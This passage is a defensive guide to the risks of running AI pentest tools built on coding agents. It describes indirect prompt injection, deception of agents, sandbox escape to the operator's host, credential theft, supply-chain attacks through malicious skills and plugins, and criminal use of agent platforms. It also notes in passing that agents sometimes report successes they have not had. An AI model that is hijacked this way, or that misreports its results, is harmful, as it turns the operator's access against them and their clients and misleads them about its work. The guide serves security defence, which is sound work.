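# Running AI penetration-testing tools built on coding agents against untrusted targets: what is exposed and how to contain it

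## How an AI pentest tool works and where an attacker can reach it

An AI pentest tool is software that uses a language model to find or exploit security vulnerabilities with little human direction, by reading a program's code or by probing a running system. Many of these tools are built on a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a general program in which a language model reads files and runs commands. The operator, the person or organisation running the tool, often uses an everyday work machine. The tool then spends hours on material written by strangers, some of whom may want to attack the operator.

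Penetration testing and code auditing are much older than the AI tools that now do them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *penetration testing*, describes testing in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, often with the same tools as attackers. In a code audit, the auditor instead looks for flaws by reading the source code. NIST (2021) included both code scanning and tests from outside in its recommended minimum techniques for checking software, and told developers to check the libraries and packages they include as well as their own code.

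How much the tester knows at the start greatly affects the test. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a black-box tester receives only the identity of the target and works as an outside attacker would. A white-box tester also gets source code, documentation and network diagrams, and can find logic flaws that are hard to see from outside. A grey-box tester gets something in between, such as a low-privilege user account.

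We will use one example throughout. A client builds its product on a third-party library and asks a consultant whether the library is safe. The consultant downloads the library's repository to a laptop and runs an AI pentest tool there to look for vulnerabilities. This is white-box testing, and the laptop is the host, meaning the operator's own machine outside any sandbox.

### One turn of the agent loop

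A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop. In Anthropic's own terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same one for Claude Code. On the consultant's laptop it runs roughly like this:

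1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the consultant's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the library's README file.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission settings and, if they allow it, runs the command.
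4. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again.

Anthropic calls that round trip a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the request to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's narrower sense is more useful for tracing an attack. A complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's developer kit doesn't limit the number unless the operator sets a limit.

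An attacker gets in at step 4. At first the prompt contains text from the tool's developers and the consultant, plus any instruction files the coding agent loads from the repository at startup. After the agent reads its first file, the prompt also contains text from that file's author. As Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a README read in the first turn is still part of the input thirty turns later, when the model is choosing a different command. It stays there unless the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary to save space, and the summary may well include some of it.

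Where the model's commands run matters more here than where the model runs, since the model is usually on the provider's servers. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve popular open-source AI pentest tools and divided each into an orchestrator, a worker and a front-end for the user. The orchestrator runs the model loop and holds the keys, memory and policy. The worker executes commands, typically in Kali Linux, a version of Linux stocked with security tools, and is usually the only part that connects to the target.

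That division describes the tools, but a given installation may not enforce it. If the consultant installs a coding agent and turns off its protections, the orchestrator and worker are the same program running under the same user account. A command that can read the library can then read everything else the consultant can read.

A sandbox enforces limits on what a program can reach, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares several kinds. The lightest uses operating-system rules to restrict which files and network addresses a process may use. A container gives the process its own view of files, other processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel does not directly control the host, but could still escape through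 a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine.

Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If a consultant turns on the sandbox and then connects a browser tool through an MCP server, the sandbox does not cover the browser tool.

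A coding agent's approval mode determines which commands it may run without asking a person. Once a command is running, only the sandbox limits what it can reach. Claude Code's approval modes range from asking about anything that the operator has not already allowed to accepting file edits automatically. Newer settings in both Claude Code and Codex leave the approval decision to a classifier, a model that judges whether a command looks safe. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack from July 2026 that succeeded against both products in those settings, during a job very like the consultant's. The twelve tools that Pasquini and colleagues studied required little approval anyway, because their developers built them to run autonomously.

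### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data so that a model reading the data acts for the attacker. The term dates from 2022. The consultant's concern is the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system but writes something that the system will later process. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls such an attack on an agent "agent hijacking" and treats it as the latest case of an old problem, in which a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data.

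Programmers have solved that problem for databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix exists for language models because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text, and predicts the next one.

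Harnesses label the parts of the prompt. In Codex, each item has a role, such as developer or user, which Bolin describes as showing how much weight the content should have. Developers train models to respect these rankings, but the label is only one input to the model's prediction, and other features of the text also affect it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that how the passage sounds tends to affect this representation more than its label does.

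*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how 14 open-weight models behaved when given two or more instructions that no single reply could satisfy. The tests kept the wording fixed and varied only how each instruction arrived. Across both families of Qwen models, an operator's policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with a later line. The gpt-oss models received the policy in a developer message and mostly followed it when they took an action at all. The models rarely mentioned the conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one side of a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it.

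These conflicts were harmless, such as which file to write, and the models were not the strongest on the market, so the results don't estimate how often an attack on Claude Code would succeed. They show that the same label can take priority in one model but not in another, which is a weakness in a security control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

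Pasquini and colleagues report that modern models reliably spot explicit injected commands, and that attacks of this kind now mostly fail. New attacks can be much more effective than known ones. In CAISI's tests on a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new attack that testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. Those rates are out of date, but they are a reason to distrust a good score against older attacks. Pasquini and colleagues also found that deception still works on current models. The attacker arranges the target so that an unsafe action looks like a sensible step in the test. A filter that searches for hidden instructions won't catch this, because the attack doesn't contain any.

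David C therefore prefers the comparison to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C considers language models inherently confusable and sees the designer's task as reducing the chance of a failure and the damage it does, mainly through safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model.

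### What the adversary controls and wants

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and wants. Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing in advance about the operator or the tool and can only change the target, though in any way they like. A hostile target is one whose contents an attacker controls. The attacker's goal is remote code execution on the host, which means running their own code on the operator's machine. In tests, Pasquini and colleagues escaped to the host in some form from ten of the twelve tools.

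An attacker can reach the agent without breaking into the consultant's network, because the consultant brings in the attacker's material and points the agent at it. If the target is a library, the attacker might be a maintainer, someone who has taken over a maintainer's account, or someone who has slipped a change into a published package. The client may have used the library for years without trouble, but that is little evidence that the version released last week is safe.

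A hostile repository and a hostile live system give the adversary different openings. The adversary finished the repository's files before the audit began, so they cannot change in response to what the agent does, and as long as none of them runs, their author learns nothing about the audit. The consultant can also do most of the work with the worker cut off from the network. But the files are on the laptop from the start, and some may be settings or scripts that development tools load automatically.

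A live system, such as a website or a remote server, isn't on the consultant's laptop, but its owner can see the requests arrive, work out that an agent is sending them, and tailor the replies to it. The agent needs network access to run the test, and the same connection can carry stolen data out. If the agent downloads something from the live system, the consultant also has hostile files on the laptop, as when the target is itself a set of files.

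What the adversary stands to gain depends on the machine. Pasquini and colleagues name the keys and the records of earlier jobs that AI pentest tools tend to keep, and Anthropic lists the credential files that developers commonly have lying about. On a consultant's laptop the two lists add up to something like this:

| On the laptop | What it offers the adversary |
| --- | --- |
| Keys for the model provider | Use of the model at the consultant's expense |
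| Tokens for commercial attack tools | Use of those tools in the consultant's name |
| Findings, logs and agent memory from other jobs | Other clients' passwords, internal documents and unrepaired vulnerabilities |
| Cloud credentials (AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Kubernetes) | Control of whatever servers and data the consultant can manage |
| Git passwords and package-registry tokens | A chance to alter code or publish packages as the consultant |
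| Private keys | Access to other machines |
| The laptop and its network connection | A base for attacks on others, which will appear to come from the consultant |

The third row is probably the worst for a consultant, because the loss falls on clients who had nothing to do with the library. The worry predates AI. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* said every test plan should specify how assessors would store, encrypt and remove a client's data, and suggested using laptops reserved for assessments.

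### Why a security tool is a harder case than a coding assistant

An ordinary coding assistant has the same loop and the same weakness, but it mostly works on code that its user's own team wrote, where anything odd is a reason to stop. An AI pentest tool is supposed to investigate odd things, such as a stray password or an unexplained program, so an adversary can plant them as bait. Instructing the model to avoid everything suspicious would make it useless for pentesting.

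The tool also has to trigger a suspected flaw to confirm it, and to do that the agent may build the library, run its test suite or try a program it found on the target. Each of these runs somebody else's code on the worker. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that the range of legitimate actions in this field is too wide for any practical restriction to prevent all abuse, and they design on the assumption that the adversary will eventually control the worker.

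Some standard network tests send specially crafted packets, which requires low-level network access, so developers give their containers extra privileges. In all the tools that Pasquini and colleagues tested, the worker ran with administrator rights inside its environment. Some developers granted more privileges than the tests needed, for convenience. The consultant's job needs hardly any of these privileges, because reading a library takes no special network access, but a tool built mainly for black-box testing may start with all of them anyway.

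Pasquini and colleagues add that these precautions are useful even without an adversary, because a model that makes a planning error can do the same damage as a manipulated one. They go a little far in saying that a tool that withstands deliberate manipulation is therefore safe from accidents. A sandbox protects the laptop from both, but it doesn't protect a client's live database that the tool has permission to access.

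When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading the library should therefore have no more access to the consultant's laptop than the consultant would give the library's author, but an agent running under the consultant's own account has much more access than that.

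## Choosing a tool: how they are built on coding agents and how they have spread

The many AI pentest tools available differ most in how their developers attached them to a coding agent. Some are little more than text that the agent reads at startup. In others, a separate program starts the agent, or a server gives it extra tools to call. This design determines which code runs on the consultant's laptop by default. It also affects the price and how much of the tool the consultant can inspect or alter.

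### Instructions, subagents and skills

The simplest way to turn a coding agent into a security tester is to give it different instructions. RAPTOR (2025), by Gadi Evron, Daniel Cuthbert and three others, does this with Claude Code. The consultant downloads the RAPTOR repository and starts Claude Code inside it. Claude Code then loads the project's instruction file, as it would in any other repository.

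RAPTOR always keeps one short instruction file in the prompt. Guidance on adversarial thinking loads when it becomes relevant, and nine "expert personas", such as a penetration tester and a fuzzing strategist, load only on request. RAPTOR also has skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task, and a subagent for offensive testing, which is a separate run of the model with its own instructions. Python code starts conventional security programs. Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for risky patterns, and American Fuzzy Lop feeds a program malformed inputs to try to crash it.

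By default, Claude Code, the scanners and any part of the library that the fuzzer executes all run on the host under the consultant's user account. RAPTOR's developers warn that it will install tools without asking unless the operator uses their devcontainer, a ready-made container of about 6 GB. But that container runs in Docker's privileged mode because one of the debuggers needs it, and this mode removes much of the protection a container normally gives.

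RAPTOR is free, quick to set up and mostly plain text, so anyone can read and change it. An operator can cap the spending on each scan, and in a benchmark that the developers call experimental, writing an exploit cost about three cents in model use. The documentation describes RAPTOR as a spare-time project "held together by vibe coding and duct tape", and the developers class its web testing as a stub. They also point out that CodeQL's licence doesn't allow commercial use, which is a problem for the consultant because the audit is a paid job.

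### Programs that start a coding agent

In PentestGPT, by contrast, a separate program starts the coding agent, gives it a task and collects the result. The first version, which Gelei Deng and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, mainly gave advice. Three model sessions kept a tree of tasks up to date while a person carried out the test step by step. In version 1.0, which the software catalogue DEV.co dates to 24 December 2025, a coding agent carries out the test instead. The program takes Claude Code or Codex through fixed stages and passes the findings of each stage to the next. In a test of a client's system, the stages are asset discovery, vulnerability identification and a report. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) points out that nobody has to approve anything along the way.

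For a local run, the consultant installs the coding agent and logs in to it, and the agent works directly on the host. The alternative is a Docker image that contains both coding agents. The consultant logs in once, and the login tokens stay in Docker volumes, storage areas that survive when the container is deleted. This avoids repeated logins, but it also means that a new container starts with the old credentials.

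PentestGPT's documents describe different versions of the program. The website advertises version 1.0 as "Docker-First". The *Claude guide*, a set of working notes on a newer design, leaves isolation to whoever deploys the tool and says the main Docker image does not yet contain the new agent. PentestGPT's best-known score, 90 of 104 practice challenges from the security company XBOW, dates from December 2025, and the developers describe it as a historical result. A consultant should find out which version a given command installs before relying on these descriptions or the score.

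Artemis, from Stanford University, adds a supervising model that starts Codex instances to search for vulnerabilities (SourcePulse, *ARTEMIS by Stanford-Trinity*). There is fairly good evidence that the supervisor helps. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared Artemis with six existing AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Artemis came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Codex without the supervisor did worse than most of the professionals.

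The comparison covered one network, ten people and the models of 2025, so the ranking may not mean much now. The gap between Codex alone and Codex under a supervisor is more useful to someone choosing a tool. Some variants of Artemis cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, although an hourly rate is a poor guide to the cost of each vulnerability found. Pasquini and colleagues list Artemis's container as optional, so a consultant who runs Artemis without it has several Codex instances running directly on the laptop.

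DarkMoon, from the French company ASC-IT, is built on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The consultant runs an installation script and a launch script on the host. DarkMoon accepts either a cloud model or a local one, and a local model would keep client data away from the model provider. According to the tool-review site AppSec Santa, OpenCode does the planning, an MCP server executes approved actions, and the attack programs sit in a separate Docker container. The repository has 50 agent definitions in plain text, but only six of the areas they cover have coded workflows. In the others, the model follows written instructions on which programs to run.

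AppSec Santa describes DarkMoon's container as isolated from the host, but Pasquini and colleagues escaped from it to the host. SecurityBrief UK reports that ASC-IT describes the free edition as having no features held back but sells a paid edition with a "hardened runtime", and a consultant would reasonably count isolation as a feature.

These programs suit long jobs because ordinary code keeps track of the stages and the operator can leave them running overnight. But the operator gives up the approval step, since there may be nobody at the keyboard to approve actions.

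### Shannon and T3MP3ST

Keygraph's *Shannon* is another of these programs, but instead of starting Claude Code's command-line program, it uses Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software library that provides a similar agent loop. Shannon reads a web application's source code and then attacks a running copy of the application. One command on the host downloads an image of about 1 GB and starts a worker container that lasts only for that scan.

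This leaves only the launcher, Docker, the saved credentials and the results on the host. But the image contains all of Shannon, so the model loop and the model key are presumably in the same container as the attack tools. Shannon reports only the vulnerabilities it has exploited, so the consultant gets fewer false alarms but may miss real flaws that the agent failed to exploit. Shannon also needs a running web application, so the consultant could use it on the client's product but not on the library alone.

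Keygraph offers a free edition for local testing and a commercial edition that customers can host themselves. It promises that source code never leaves the customer's network with the commercial edition. This can be true only if the model also runs on that network, because a cloud model has to receive the code it analyses.

T3MP3ST, which a researcher using the name elder-plinius published in the summer of 2026, has no model of its own and requires no new keys. It coordinates Claude Code, Codex or Hermes sessions that are already running on the computer, according to Antipov (2026), in *Скачал с GitHub, указал цель — и вот твой ИИ-агент уже взломал Пентагон*. It also drives a coding agent from outside, but it is the least isolated of the group because the sessions run on the host with whatever logins and permissions the consultant gave them for other work. T3MP3ST blocks its built-in network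 tools from contacting public addresses outside the permitted target, but a coding agent can usually run network commands without those tools.

T3MP3ST solved 90.1% of the XBOW challenges at the first attempt. In a test on ten real vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, a single agent gave the right file, line and type for eight, and the full set of tools found all ten. The developers argue that the model can't have memorised the answers because the vulnerabilities became public after its training. The test is small, but it is closer to the consultant's job than the XBOW challenges are. Antipov says that reconnaissance is stable and that tests have confirmed that the single-agent attack loop works, but coordinating several agents at once is still experimental.

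### Security tools on an MCP server

Pentest-AI, installed as the package ptai, adds tools to a coding agent without modifying the agent itself. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or VS Code supplies the model, so the consultant needs no separate model key and can switch agents while keeping the same security tools. Version 1.6.2 dates from 16 November 2026.

This tool does more of its security work in ordinary code than RAPTOR does. When the model identifies a possible flaw, a checking program (the developers call it an oracle) repeats the attack and runs a control, which is a similar request that should fail. A finding counts as verified only if the attack works and the control fails, and the model cannot assign that status itself.

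ptai also enforces the limits of a test in code. In its mode for bug bounties, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, it refuses addresses outside the agreed scope and keeps to an agreed rate of requests. Telling a model to "go slowly" would not guarantee that rate. At three requests a second, a full pass over the developers' test application took 51 minutes and about 8,700 requests.

The weak point is that the ptai server, like other MCP servers, runs outside Codex's sandbox and so has the laptop's ordinary network access. The consultant installs it on the host with pipx, which keeps a program's Python libraries separate from others but does not restrict what the program can reach. The setup wizard also registers the server in the user's global settings, which makes the attack tools available in sessions unrelated to pentesting. The consultant should prefer the per-repository setup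 that the developers document.

ptai keeps its findings in a database on the laptop, but whatever the agent reads still goes to the model provider. It is a poor fit for the library because most of its probes are for web applications.

### A vendor's reference harness

If the library is in C or C++, the closest match is Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), which Anthropic published in May 2026. Part of it is a set of Claude Code skills, much like RAPTOR's. The skills for threat modelling, scanning and triage only read and write files, and Anthropic considers them safe on the host as long as a person approves each tool use. The rest is an autonomous pipeline that executes the target's code, and it won't start outside a sandbox unless the operator overrides the check. It works like this:

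1. The pipeline compiles the library with a detector that turns memory errors into visible crashes.
2. A recon agent reads the source and divides it into parts that handle different kinds of input, so that later agents don't all converge on the same bug.
3. Several find agents work in parallel, each in its own container. Each writes malformed inputs until one of them crashes the program three times out of three.
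4. A verifying agent tries the input in a fresh container. It receives the input and nothing else from the find agent.
5. A judge agent compares the crash with earlier ones and discards duplicates.
6. A report agent assesses how an attacker could exploit the bug and how serious that would be.
7. On a separate command, a patch agent writes a fix. Another agent checks that the code builds, the crash is gone, the library's own tests still pass, and a new find agent can't get around the fix.

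The fourth step would improve most of the other tools. The verifier receives only the input, so a find agent that reasons its way to a false result can't pass that reasoning on.

The operator runs three programs on the host: Docker, the pipeline's launcher and, for the interactive skills, Claude Code. This build has the best isolation of any here, but adapting it takes work. Anthropic calls the pipeline "a reference, not a product" and does not maintain it. To adapt it to another language, the consultant has to decide what counts as a finding, what a proof looks like and how to build the target in a container. Anthropic's suggested timetable puts a first scan on day one, the pipeline's first run on day two, adaptation on days three to five and regular autonomous scanning in week two. That schedule suits a company with hundreds of repositories better than a consultant with one library and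 a fixed fee.

Findings still have to be triaged and patched after the scan, and Anthropic reports that many of its partners now find this to be their bottleneck. Anthropic also offers a hosted product, Claude Security. An operator who uses it avoids the engineering work but gives up control over how the scan works, and the client would have to agree to a hosted service handling the code.

### How far the tools have spread

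The easiest figures to find are stars on GitHub, where most of these projects publish their code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so it is weak evidence that anybody runs the tool. In June 2026 Pasquini and colleagues counted 25,951 stars for Strix, 17,668 for PentAGI and 13,661 for PentestGPT, but only 519 for Artemis and 379 for DarkMoon. RAPTOR went from zero stars in October 2025 to 1,033 by the end of January. Anthropic's harness had 133 after ten days. SourcePulse's *T3MP3ST by elder-plinius* lists 4,308 stars for T3MP3ST about a week after its creation, when much of what it advertised was still experimental.

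A tool's star count doesn't show how secure it is either. Pasquini and colleagues tested twelve tools and reached the host from the default configuration of PentAGI, which had the second-most stars. They found no reliable escape from Strix, which had the most stars, or from Artemis (second-fewest) with its container enabled.

Usage figures are scarce. By default, PentestGPT sends its developers anonymous session data, including the type of target and the duration but not command output or credentials. The developers could count sessions from this data, but their README gives only the benchmark score. There is better evidence that the tools have become more autonomous. In 2024 PentestGPT advised a person, and by the end of 2025 both it and Artemis were running tests on their own.

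### Criminal use

The most detailed public account of one of these tools at work concerns a criminal's use of Cairn, an open-source platform that sets several AI agents to work on a problem. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported in October that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen copies of Cairn in malicious use. Their operators had accidentally exposed them to the internet, so he could watch the agents work.

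*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, describes the most active operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker who began on 25 September. By mid-October, the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 company sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Fagerland put the total cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each success.

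Agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, but several of the victims Reuters identified from the Cairn data, including the appliance maker SharkNinja, acknowledged a break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0, has written that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks". Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counted at least three groups or individuals abusing it.

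Legitimate operators could also expose their copies by mistake. If the consultant did, a stranger could read about the client's vulnerabilities before the client had fixed them.

CyberStrikeAI began as an open-source pentesting tool, and the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September 2026. Within weeks, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered the security company TrendAI's analysis of attacks that used the tool against Japanese targets. In November the security company Kaspersky described another campaign, against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. ThreatBook then discontinued the tool and removed it from GitHub, as The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported on 30 November.

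By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks (independent copies of the code), and some are still online. The withdrawal probably hurts honest users more than criminals, who can keep using any working copy they have. Honest users lose the official updates, and ThreatBook tells them to question the safety of any fork.

In late November the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned of automated attacks using tools including CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and PentAGI. The Swiss agency added that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. Website owners now have good reason to set traps for such agents, and Pasquini and colleagues have released BlackSea, a free program for setting them. These traps may well catch authorised testers along with criminals.

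### The builds compared

For the consultant's library, isolation should probably matter most, because the work involves running a stranger's code. That favours Anthropic's harness if the library is in C or C++. For other languages, RAPTOR is easier to adapt, but the consultant would have to provide the isolation.

| Build | On the host by default | Ease and cost | Control | Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
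| Instructions, subagents and skills (RAPTOR) | Claude Code, scanners, fuzzers and the target's code | Quick to set up; free apart from model use | High: mostly text that the operator can edit | Optional container, in privileged mode |
| Program that starts a coding agent (PentestGPT, Artemis, DarkMoon) | The whole agent in a local PentestGPT run or in Artemis without its container; setup scripts for DarkMoon | Moderate setup; long runs add to model costs | The tool directs the run; no approval of single commands | Docker, optional in some tools |
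| Agent loop as a library (Shannon) | Launcher, Docker, saved credentials and results | One command; free and paid editions | A settings file and a fixed pipeline | Throwaway container for each scan |
| Coordinator of open sessions (T3MP3ST) | The coordinator and every coding agent that it uses | No new keys | Limits on its own network tools | Whatever the open sessions already have |
| MCP server (ptai) | The server, any added scanners and the coding agent | Quick to set up; uses the agent's existing model access | Code enforces scope, request rate and verification | None of its own; outside Codex's sandbox |
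| Vendor's reference harness (Anthropic) | Pipeline launcher and Docker; Claude Code for the skills | About a week to adapt; no maintenance | High: the operator can change all of it | A sandboxed container for each pipeline agent |

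## Vetting the tool before installing it

Consultants should treat an AI pentest tool as untrusted code, because strangers wrote it. A consultant downloads it from a public repository, often within months of its first release, and gives it a model API key, the client's material and sometimes administrator rights in a container. The tool also loads plugins, skills and model libraries that other people maintain and change often.

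The tool can be unsafe in three ways. Somebody may have built it, or the copy the consultant found, to do harm. The tool may be sound but load a dependency that an attacker has altered. Or honest developers may have chosen unsafe default settings. A check that catches one of these problems often misses the others.

### Malicious tools and skills

Attackers often exploit the demand for AI software by faking it. The security company Sophos reviewed a year of customer incidents, up to June 2026, that its staff had tagged as involving AI. In nearly all of the 34 cases where the tag proved correct, attackers made fake versions of real AI sites and programs to spread malware. The fakes used well-known names such as Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, so this is better evidence about the risk of downloading a coding agent than a pentest tool.

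Anyone can publish a skill. The antivirus company ESET (2026) reported in July 2026 that it had scanned almost 900,000 skills from popular repositories, considered more than 25,000 suspicious, and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious. The malicious count had been about 600 in March, when ESET had scanned only 60,000 skills. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.3%, and much of the rise in the malicious count comes from scanning more skills.

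Other counts vary with what they include. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. It also cites a study by the security company Snyk that found a critical issue in 13.4% of skills, but Snyk counted exposed secrets as well as malware.

ESET's labels are also hard to apply to penetration testing. One group of the skills it calls "malicious" simulates attacks, including credential theft, with well-known offensive programs such as Mimikatz and BloodHound. ESET accepts that authorised defenders have legitimate uses for such tools. Among the skills it examined more closely, 84% ran commands and 31% downloaded third-party tools, but a legitimate pentest skill would normally do both. Obfuscation, which ESET also found in 31%, is a better warning sign because an honest developer has much less reason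 to hide what a skill does.

The consultant can't rely on the coding agent to refuse a malicious skill. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes tests by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. Claude Code and Codex may do better, but their refusals shouldn't be the main defence. Skills presented as security scanners don't help much either. ESET found that some only look up files and addresses in online databases of known threats, and an agent may then confidently report that a skill is "safe".

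### Compromised dependencies

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used a security scanner to reach LiteLLM, a library that many AI programs share. LiteLLM lets a program call models from different providers through one interface, so it is a natural choice for an AI pentest tool that supports several models.

*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to Trivy, a popular open-source scanner. The attackers first abused an automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's build process ran the poisoned Trivy component, which gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two versions that stole credentials and installed a lasting backdoor.

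PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, quarantined LiteLLM about three hours after the first malicious version was uploaded. LiteLLM is downloaded roughly 3.4 million times a day, or about 400,000 times in a typical three-hour period, although anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have received clean code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to attacks on KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and on the telnyx package three days later.

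A long-established security program can therefore be the weak point, and AI pentest tools tend to install several of them. Another attack came in May, when a worm that started in the TanStack packages spread to more than 160 others within hours, including some from the AI company Mistral, VentureBeat reported.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is a package of skills, MCP server settings and similar additions that a coding agent installs from a catalogue called a marketplace. To stop a plugin from changing after somebody reviews it, the marketplace can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of the code.

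AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that this pin did not work reliably in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that the code it received matched. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could return different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. This allowed remote code execution with the user's access.

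The attacker did have to control the repository, but AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills already in use through takeovers of their repositories. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that was harmless when installed could become harmful later.

AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it has an incentive to make the problem sound large. Its "millions of agents" figure is the number exposed to the flaw, not the number attacked. But there is good evidence that the flaw was real, because OpenAI's public changelog includes a matching fix.

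Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Four days after the flaw was published, Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot and that Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that Anthropic's release notes left out the fix, and it found no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A consultant who relies on release notes or a CVE-based scanner could easily keep running an old version.

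### Unsafe defaults in an honest tool

A user who read the code of an earlier version of Shannon, Keygraph's web-application tester, posted a list of problems as a public issue. None of them suggested bad intent:

- The container ran without Docker's filter on system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. It also shared the host's facilities for communication between processes.
- An optional router for model requests accepted connections from the whole local network, and its fixed key was in the public repository. Other people on the network could have used the operator's paid model account.
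- Shannon passed all its environment variables, the named settings in which operators often keep keys, to the program that controlled its browser.
- The model ran with its permission checks turned off while reading a stranger's source code.
- The page that showed current tests and their targets required no login.

The container settings removed a layer of protection and made an escape easier, but they would not have let an attacker out by themselves. Developers often loosen these settings to get a browser working inside a container, which may have happened here.

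Keygraph (2026) dropped the router mode in version 1.1.0, released on 21 April, and made the target's repository read-only inside the container. The release notes list no change to the system-call filter, the shared process communication or the environment variables. Outsiders can't easily repair the rest, because Keygraph states in its README that the project is not accepting outside changes. DevamShah acknowledged that notice in *Security hardening, CLI bug fixes, and SARIF report output*, which proposed tighter file permissions and defences against prompt injection. Anyone installing Shannon now should read the current settings, since both the complaint and the release notes may be out of date.

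### Step 1: confirm the publisher

The consultant should start from the developers' own website or paper and follow its link to the repository, instead of using a search result or an advertisement. If the tool also comes as a package, the package page and the repository should link to each other. The consultant should also check how old the account that owns the repository is, whether the repository is a fork, and whether it has recently changed owners.

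This catches imitations and unofficial copies, including the CyberStrikeAI forks that remain online after ThreatBook's withdrawal. It would not have caught the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious versions came through the real publisher's account. The names on individual changes are even weaker evidence, since VentureBeat reports that the TanStack worm wrote its changes under an invented "claude" identity to get past code review.

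### Step 2: pin and verify the version

The consultant should choose one release and record its full commit hash or, for a container image, its digest, which is a fingerprint of the image's contents. After the download, the consultant should check that the fingerprint matches the recorded one, a step the four coding agents left out. A lockfile does the same job for the tool's dependencies by listing the exact version of every package, ideally with a fingerprint for each. The consultant should also update the coding agent to a version that includes the Plugin4Shell fixes and turn off automatic plugin updates.

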